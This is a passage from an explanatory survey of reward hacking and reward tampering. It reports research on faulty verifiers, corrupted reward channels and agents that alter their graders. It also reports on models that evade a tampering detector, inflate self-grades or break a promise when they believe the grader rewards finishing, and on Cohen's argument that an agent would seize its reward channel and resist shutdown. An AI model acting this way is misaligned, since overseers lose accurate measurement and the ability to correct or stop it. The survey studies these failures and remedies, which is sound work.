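If the false-positive rate is 10 per cent and the false-negative rate is 30 per cent, correcting for these errors changes a measured reward of 1 to 1.5 and a measured reward of 0 to −0.17. The corrected reward then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 for a wrong one.

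Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation undo any shift or rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This makes the updates larger and the KL penalty relatively weaker, which restores the balance that the errors had upset, but it can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

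El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction on random errors and on real reward models, estimating the error rates from a fifth of the problems. With AceMath-7B-RM, which rejects many correct answers, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent. With a reward model for code that accepted 53 per cent of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another. In one test with random errors, the corrected run reached 71.0 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent for the run with true rewards. They suggest that the correction also helps the model to generalise. Another possibility is that the correction helped by making the updates larger, and that larger updates would have improved the run with true rewards too.

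*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar correction and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that a small verifier can estimate this rate during training by rechecking about 10 per cent of the rejected answers. The second correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong stored answers even when it used the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested on exploitable false positives.

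A second verifier can recover right answers that the first one rejected. *TinyV* (2025) adds a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that checks only the answers a rule-based checker has turned down. The tests used the checker's natural false negatives, which came mostly from differences in language, format and notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, the addition improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6 per cent. The paper does not report how often the second verifier accepts wrong answers. That figure matters because this arrangement sends all gibberish to the second verifier, and the fine-tuned judge that accepted a single bracket was used in the same way.

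Egashira and colleagues tried to counter exploitable false positives by switching to a perfect checker at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty checker then rewarded everything, so nearly all the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.

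Developers can also repair the judge itself. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without the repair. A new search still found strings that the repaired judge accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

### When a more accurate reward model trains more slowly

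A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still produce a weak training signal. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. They also measure *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers the language model is likely to give.

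Suppose a language model tends to give three answers to a question, one bad, one fair and one good. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. Subtracting the average score leaves −0.01, 0 and +0.01 for the first reward model, and −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2 for the second. The second reward model is less accurate, but it therefore moves the language model away from the bad answer much faster.

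Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3), other things being equal. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the lower bound on this time tenfold. The bound holds no matter how accurate the reward model is.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a high-quality reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained several proxies on the reward model's labels and also made a flattened version of the reward model, which kept every answer in the right order but moved the scores closer together. They first put all the rewards on a common scale so that differences in variance didn't just reflect different units. The flattened version had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11, while one proxy had an accuracy of only 66 per cent on the language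 model's own answers but a variance of 0.63.

Training with the flattened version raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with a proxy even raised the true reward more than training with the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because of the choice of rewards, since the flattened version was designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

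This experiment used RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. That division would enlarge the small gaps between the flattened scores, along with any errors in them.

The advantage of a high-variance proxy is greatest early in training. The true reward then levels off sooner than it would with an accurate reward, and it may fall as the model exploits the proxy's mistakes. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them.

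The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's usual answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. A ranking of reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't show this. Such a ranking is more useful for picking the best of several finished answers, which depends on the order of the scores and not the gaps between them.

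## When the agent can change the measurement

The graders described so far were faulty before training began, and the model only had to find the faults. An agent that acts in the world, or on the computer that runs its tests, may also be able to create a fault. The cleaning robot could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the camera lens. This is reward tampering, a form of reward hacking in which the agent changes the measuring or scoring process. Testing the camera beforehand would not reveal the problem, because the camera works until the robot covers it.

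### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. It runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can replace its observations with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use it.

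An agent that maximises reward would program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, because its reward is part of what it observes. It need not be sure that the box exists. If the agent expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box, at the latest, when it thinks the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds for r̄ = 0.5.

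An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would also use the box, to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that scores points for correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. But a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from the output of a program it wrote itself.

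Ring and Orseau then allowed the world to rewrite the agent's code. The reward-maximising agent can already use the box to give itself full reward, so the only remaining threat is a change to the code that keeps the box running. They argue that, in a simplified case, this agent's best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent avoids the box because its goal is to gain knowledge, but that goal gives it no particular reason to do a task such as cleaning a floor. A designer who wants a task done still needs a reward that the agent won't fake.

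### True and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives every state two rewards. The *true reward* corresponds to r* and the *observed reward* to m, the number the agent receives. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading, so the shower has an observed reward of 1 whatever its true reward.

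Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem about *regret*, the amount by which an agent's true reward falls short of the best possible in its world. If any corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with another in which the true rewards are reversed. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a state with true reward r in one world has true reward 1 − r in the other. The corruption functions differ so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, and it therefore behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the second.

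Let M and L be the highest and lowest totals that any agent could earn in the first world. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world the highest possible total is t − L, so the agent's regret there is (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L. The two regrets add up to M − L, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the world where M − L is largest gives the theorem. The house robot therefore can't play safe by leaving the shower and baking cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupted one.

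Designers can usually assume that most readings are right, but this is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, many states have high rewards, and at most two states are corrupted. An agent that maximises observed reward can still lose 1 − 1/n of a point per step in these worlds, where n is the number of states that might be corrupted. With 100 such states, it loses 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step.

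A few corrupted states do so much damage because the agent looks for the state with the highest reward reading and then stays there. In the worst case, that state has the lowest true reward, while another corrupted state has the highest true reward and the lowest reading. An agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it can't tell from its data which states are corrupted.

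The same paper includes a small simulation on a grid where one tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and four other tiles had a true reward of 0.9. A standard Q-learning agent averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.01 in true reward. Quantilising agents, which pick at random among all the states above a reward threshold, averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, though results varied widely between runs. With only one good tile, their best average was 0.38. Quantilisation therefore works well only if good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones.

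### Checking one room from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other reading that could reveal a false one. Everitt and colleagues show how information about that reward gathered in other states can help the agent detect the error.

Suppose the house robot can work in three rooms. The true reward is 0.9 in the kitchen, 0.1 in the hall and 0 in the bathroom, where steam corrupts the signal. From each room, the robot can radio its owner to ask about the reward in all three. The table gives the answers it receives.

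| Where the robot is | Kitchen's reward | Hall's reward | Bathroom's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bathroom (corrupted) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

An ordinary learner gets only each room's report about itself, so it sees 0.9, 0.1 and 1. It moves into the bathroom and earns no true reward from then on. Knowing that at most one room is corrupted would not help, because those three readings could all be right. A robot with all nine reports can take the majority in each column and recover the true rewards. Reports from two rooms would not always be enough, because they might differ, with no third report to break the tie.

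If at most *q* states are corrupted, an agent can learn every true reward provided it can observe each one from more than 2*q* states, or from one state known to be safe. A safe state might be the laboratory, where engineers can carefully evaluate situations the agent has met elsewhere.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. An owner who is mistaken about bathrooms would give the same wrong answer in every room, so the majority would be wrong, as it sometimes was with Kohli's nine judges. The theorem also assumes that the corruption stays the same over time. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can change the corruption function, for instance by building a delusion box.

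### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when an agent that plans ahead would have a reason to tamper, using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. If a design removes every such path, the agent has no reason to tamper, however capable it is. A remaining path means only that the agent might have a reason to tamper.

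They distinguish tampering with the *reward function*, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with its *inputs*, the information the program receives about the world. In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid, and the user wants diamonds. Suppose the reward function gives +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the agent can change the value of a rock to +1. With one diamond and two rocks available, its two main plans score as follows.

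| Plan | Scored by the function in force at the end | Scored by the function in force now |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Change the function, then collect everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent receives its reward from whatever function is in force at the time, so it does better by tampering. The proposed remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*, in which the agent judges all future states by the function in force when it makes the plan. If Θₜ is the reward function at time *t* and *k* is the present, the agent maximises

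Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where R(Sₜ; Θ) is the reward that function Θ gives to the state at time *t*. In experiments described by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a standard agent quickly learned to tamper in a similar grid, while an agent using the current function did not. The standard agent collected more reward but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

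The user may later need to correct the reward function. An agent that considers how a correction would change its later actions has a reason to prevent the correction, and in the grid such an agent avoids the user. An agent that instead plans as if the current function would govern all its future actions neither avoids the user nor changes the function.

This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption fails if people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

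A second remedy is to have the agent learn the intended reward from the user in a way that its actions can't bias. The agent then has no incentive to steer the user towards an easier goal, but it may seek more information than the user wants to give. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

Neither remedy prevents the agent from tampering with the reward function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can put fake diamonds into its own field of view, and even an unaltered reward function would count them. The proposed remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the raw image. An agent that predicts well must track the real diamonds, because the fakes may later disappear, so its beliefs contain information that the image lacks.

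This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and if observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. The reward could instead depend on the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, rewarding the agent only for following it would prevent input tampering, but a designer who could write down such a reward could program the policy directly.

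### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, looked for a remedy that would work with standard learning algorithms. In their method, a supervisor scores actions for their overall desirability, including later effects, so the agent only has to maximise immediate approval. At every step the algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent takes one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

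Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which has an approval of 1, or to tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. If the agent asks about the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. If the action it asks about is drawn separately from the action it takes, the extra 10 points are added half the time, whichever action it asks about. Working then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5. The average update depends only on the difference between these scores, which is one point in favor of working, the same as it would be without tampering.

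The team tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The positions of movable blocks store the agent's feedback, so moving a block changes the feedback. The table shows the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return on the main task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
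| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6 per cent of episodes involve accidental contact with the blocks, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving them. Much of the improvement came from approval alone, because an agent that maximises only immediate approval has no reason to look for the blocks. It tampered only when they lay in its path. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

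The tampering detector missed no cases when the team tested it on a separate agent. But the agent trained with the penalty learned to tamper without setting off the detector, and did so in 46 per cent of episodes.

The guarantee for decoupled approval holds only if tampering changes the scores for all possible questions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises the score only for questions about that same action, as when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. The method also needs accurate judgements of actions that nobody has carried out. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards supplied these judgements, so the results are only weak evidence of how well human supervisors would do.

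### How often language models alter their graders

The simplest way to give a language model control of its reward is to let it grade itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way. (*Wireheading* is an older term for seizing control of one's own reward signal.) On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured against reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was an external grade.

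In a third condition, the model graded itself but the grade did not affect its reward. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they set the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from the model's control over its reward. The effect was smaller on tasks with clearer answers, at about 0.20 for judging whether a film review was positive. Mistral-7B inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 per cent of the sums right.

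Other experiments gave models a grader they could alter but were not supposed to. Gupta and Joshi report two of them. In Khalifa's experiment, the models learned to exploit this access in two of eight cases with reinforcement learning alone, and in two of six cases where fine-tuning came first. The hacking peaked at 80 to 90 per cent of attempts. In Wu's experiment, the early hacking attempts of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed and became rarer before it succeeded. By the end, it hacked in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems.

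Researchers deliberately left the grader open to change in these experiments, so the results show what can happen in training, not how often it happens in commercial systems. Two tests of finished products give less specific evidence, because they count ways of fooling a grader as well as ways of altering one. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, found some reward hacking in all three proprietary agents it examined, and much more when the problem was ambiguous. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate was lower in newer versions. Gupta and Joshi cite another test, of 13 leading models using software tools, in which exploit rates ranged from 0 to 22.3 per cent.

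### Remedies for present training methods

Current-reward-function optimisation is designed for an agent that predicts the results of its plans and compares them using a reward function. Ordinary training of language models makes high-scoring answers more likely, without any such step. If a model sometimes tampers and scores well as a result, training can reinforce the tampering even if the model has no information about how the grader works. This makes tampering much like an exploitable false positive, and it may explain why only some of Khalifa's cases ended in hacking.

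Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expected methods that learn without predicting consequences to be harder to convert. They did it in their grid by having the agent learn separately how many rocks and how many diamonds it could expect to collect, but few rewards for language models can be split up this way. The closest practical equivalent is probably to score every answer with a copy of the grader that the model can't access. This protects the grader without changing the agent's incentives, and the three researchers doubt that it would work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

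Decoupled approval fits current methods better, because Uesato and colleagues analysed an algorithm's updates and did not assume that the agent has a utility function. Their proof covers policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In coding, however, the reward usually comes from running the program. Decoupling would require somebody to judge a program that the agent had not run, which would lose the main advantage of a test suite.

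In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried a related method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward, which can include an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Later rewards don't count, so the agent isn't rewarded for using one step to weaken the check on the next. In one task, the model wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, and its programs did badly on a separate set of tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

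The overseer's forecast must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the results of trial runs in another task, the hacking returned. This complicates the case for grounded rewards. Seeing the outcome helped the simulated shoppers judge a chatbot's advice, but a reward based on outcomes also gives an agent a reason to influence how those outcomes are measured. MONA avoids this, but the agent misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

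Using a monitor to set penalties can teach a model to evade the monitor, as happened with the tampering detector. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) therefore keeps the monitor out of the reward and uses it only to decide which of the model's parameters to update. The aim is to use a weak monitor without training the model to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

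A finished model might tamper even if its training gave it no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues note that when developers have given a model a particular character, it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning did not directly encourage.

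## What the agent takes the reward to mean

Most remedies for tampering try to remove the agent's reason to interfere with the measurement. They leave open whether an agent that learns its goal from rewards could ever tell that the measurement was not the goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it could not. When people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that". The paper calls the reward the "message" and the state of the world it reports the "referent".

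### The box and the camera

Cohen explained the argument at length in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. His example assumes that the designer already has a perfect basis for the reward, a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

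Nobody can hand the agent a finished model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions lead to reward. Two models fit everything it has seen. On the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two models predict the same rewards, and by Bayes' rule the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged:

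P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

A million more rewards of the same kind would not move this ratio.

The agent could use an experiment to test the distal model, which says that the reward is the number the box shows. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The equipment sets the reward to the number the camera sees, so the agent receives 1 instead of 0.6, which refutes the distal model.

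People can't easily design an experiment that rules out the proximal model. If they add a button that cancels any reward the agent has faked, a slightly longer proximal model, on which the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button, fits all the data again. Any correction has to reach the agent through some channel, and some version of the proximal model includes that channel. Cohen allows that enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model too intricate for an agent ever to consider, and he would like someone to investigate this.

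Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives an everyday example. A person watches a plate and presses a reward button whenever there is an apricot on it. At first the agent can earn the reward only by putting an apricot on the plate. Once it has more options, it could use easily made fake apricots, take over the button, change what the button does, or take over the reward signal it receives.

The page proposes a test in which the agent starts with few possible actions and gains more in stages, each of which gives it an easier way to get the reward. During the first stages, a second signal marks the fakes, and then the experimenters switch it off. If the agent keeps producing real apricots, and gets better at it as its options grow, it has probably learned to pursue apricots rather than the button. The second signal can't work permanently, because a capable enough agent could interfere with it too.

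### Six premises

The ambiguity does no harm by itself. Cohen and his co-authors need six assumptions to get from there to an agent that seizes its reward channel. Cohen defends them one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). Slightly simplified, they are:

1. The agent thinks up hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person does.
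2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it could gain by learning more.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. Experiments that separate the two models exist and are cheap, whichever model is right.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that can be won.

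The first four lead to the sheet of paper. To see how they interact, suppose that honest work earns the agent 0.6 points per step, that a card in front of the camera would earn 1, and that preparing the test costs 5 points in lost work. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability *q* and cares about the next *T* steps, the test is worth running when

q × 0.4 × T > 5

| Probability of the proximal model | Horizon at which the test starts to pay |
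|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 25 steps |
| 1 in 100 | 1,250 steps |
| 1 in a billion | 12.5 billion steps |

An agent that cares only about the next five steps can gain at most 2 points, so it would not run the test even if it were sure of the result, but an agent that plans over years would run it on a slight suspicion.

The last two premises concern what happens next. If people saw a card taped over the lens, they would take it down and switch the agent off, so to keep its reward high for a long time, the agent must first make sure that nobody can stop it. The podcast's hosts asked why it wouldn't just overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it would still have to keep people away from the computer afterwards. He also thinks the agent would always have a reason to do more. A defence against comets, for example, might cut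 the chance of losing the signal from one in a million to one in ten million, which would raise its expected reward a little. Such measures take energy, some of which people want for growing food, and the sixth premise implies that people would lose the competition for it.

Cohen argues that using other AI systems as guards would not help if they had the same kind of goal. The most advanced agent could offer to secure the guards' rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse.

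### Where the premises can fail

Cohen thinks the third premise fails for a program that has only ever played chess. A model on which reward comes from winning is far simpler than one with a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result, so a rational agent would not try to tell them apart. He expects this exception to matter less for agents that work in the real world. They need detailed knowledge of computers and cameras anyway, and once they have it, the proximal model takes little extra information to represent.

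A reward could also have more than two possible meanings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known experiment in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right. Running right was a habit that had always accompanied both the message and the referent, but it was neither of them. An agent that met Cohen's first two premises would have noticed the ambiguity and tested it.

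The fifth premise is the weakest as stated, because it shifts the burden of proof onto whoever doubts that a takeover is possible. Something can be infeasible even if no theorem rules it out. Cohen gives only a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent would break at least one premise if its makers weren't trying to avoid the problem. He calls this estimate optimistic, and it is a personal judgement that isn't based on measurement.

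Each of the main remedies in the 2022 paper removes a condition that the argument depends on, and most also make the agent somewhat less capable. A short horizon undermines the fourth premise, as the five-step agent shows. Cohen has also designed a short-horizon agent that works in a sealed room with its human operator. Opening the room ends the episode, and the agent doesn't pursue any reward beyond it. He considers this design sound but cumbersome, and expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term.

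Training on short tasks doesn't guarantee short-term desires either. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argued that sneaky power-seeking brings no benefit within the short horizons of current training, but accepted that such training might produce long-term desires by accident, and supported MONA partly for that reason.

Imitation is another way to avoid the problem, because a system that copies what a person would do isn't maximising a reward and so has no signal to secure. But it is hard to see how such a system could do much better than the people it copies. Many developers already use a milder version by penalising a model for drifting from its original policy, which came mostly from imitating human text. Cohen thinks this penalty works well while reinforcement learning is weaker than people, but will become much less useful once reinforcement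 learning is generally stronger than they are.

Two other designs break the second premise. A quantilising agent doesn't search for the best action, though Cohen's essay raises the concern that this severely limits what it can do. A pessimistic agent, which Cohen helped to design, plans for the worst of the world models it considers plausible, so it judges an untried experiment with the camera not worth the risk. The paper's last candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the goal from people's choices. Cohen argues that this evidence is still ambiguous, because the agent also observes those choices through a channel.

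### Does a trained system want its reward?

The agent in the 2022 paper is designed to choose actions that maximise the reward it predicts, so its belief about where reward comes from determines what it pursues. A trained neural network, by contrast, might correctly model its reward as coming down a wire and still have no goal involving the wire.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, summarized this objection as "reward is not the optimization target", and the phrase has become its name. Reward changes the policy by strengthening whatever computations came before it, which doesn't require the agent to want reward. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea put the point to Cohen with an analogy about dogs. A dog trained with treats may come to want treats, but when a breeder keeps the best performer from each litter, the dogs get no treats and need never learn that anyone is choosing among them.

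Turner also doubts that learning theory settles the matter. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that it tries every option often enough. A person who foresees that a drug would make them an addict can decline to try it, so the craving never forms. Similarly, an agent that has come to care about clean floors might decline to cover its camera because it foresees that it would then stop cleaning.

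Cohen replies with an example in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use its first attempts to find out what raises the score and the rest to raise it. It has to treat the score as evidence about its goal, which is all Cohen means by "trying to get reward". He thinks an agent that has found this strategy useful in games would try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. He sees no real disagreement between saying that the chess program wants to win and saying that it believes reward comes from winning.

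Humans mostly don't pursue their brain's reward signals for their own sake, and Turner's side takes this as evidence that reinforcement learners needn't pursue reward for its own sake either. Cohen objects that this treats people as pure reinforcement learners. He points out that much human behaviour is innate, and that people feel sexual attraction, for example, before any experience could have rewarded it.

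Cohen's reply on this point weakens the human analogy, but reward can still shape a policy that has no concept of reward. The video game example shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue a score it can see, but not that it will do so everywhere, since someone can play a game for points and still wash the dishes for other reasons.

The example also fits language models poorly, because the reward normally goes to the training algorithm and never appears in the text the model reads. A language model can't hold up a sheet of paper and watch the number change, so it can only pick up ideas about graders from what it reads and from the habits that training strengthens. Researchers can test whether those ideas come to guide its behaviour, at least for particular models.

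### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what users want, a model that wants to please the grader behaves the same as one that wants to please users. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, changed what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval only to protect some other goal.

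The researchers planted beliefs about what the grader and the user prefer by further training the models on invented documents. They described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader favours single quotation marks in code, and had a language model expand the description into about 4,600 memos, style guides, articles and transcripts. The documents reported what each party liked but left out how AI models behaved, because a model might simply have copied that behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models tend to recognise such a statement as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between grader and user and chose the user's style for that reason.

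A first version of the experiment, with one party at a time, failed. The team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must support the law. A model's belief about the grader could affect its beliefs about users in the same way.

Each copy of a model therefore learned two opposed preferences. In one copy, the grader *G* favours a feature *f* and some other party *D* favours its opposite. In the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of answers that contain the feature, the measure is

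R(G favours f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D favours f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team mostly reported the gap in log-odds, log[R/(1 − R)], because a share already near 0 or 1 can't move much further.

They tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please different parties: the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed only with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. This was perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training had not fully changed that.

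### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiment used four saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three points of coding style, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) and both directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

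On average across all the tasks, the grader's influence grew during the training run relative to that of each of the other three parties. The relative influence of those three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anyone's wishes. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Because the choice of quotation marks is unimportant, the team repeated the test with honesty, using the earliest and latest checkpoints. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped what the grader and the leadership wanted. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with each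 figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

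When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewards finishing, it broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, but it had done so about as often before it read any documents, so the belief did not make it more dishonest. The opposite belief made it keep its promise nine times in ten. A developer who saw only the second result would have thought the model honest. In one transcript from the first condition, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, and broke its promise.

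These rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. They come from a single run of one family of models, on fairly short programming tasks. The extra training might also have changed the models in ways nobody looked for. Bias in the documents' wording is unlikely to explain the growth, because the documents were the same for every checkpoint. A null result would be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to recall the planted beliefs during a task. Højmark and colleagues say they had to revise the documents and training many times before the measurements were reliable, and they worry that future models might notice that someone has edited their beliefs.

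The result supports part of each side's case in the dispute between Turner and Cohen. Some trained models come to act on what they think the grader wants, against their developers' stated wishes. But the early checkpoint, which had also been through reinforcement learning, did this much less, which fits Turner's view that training on reward doesn't automatically produce a desire for it.

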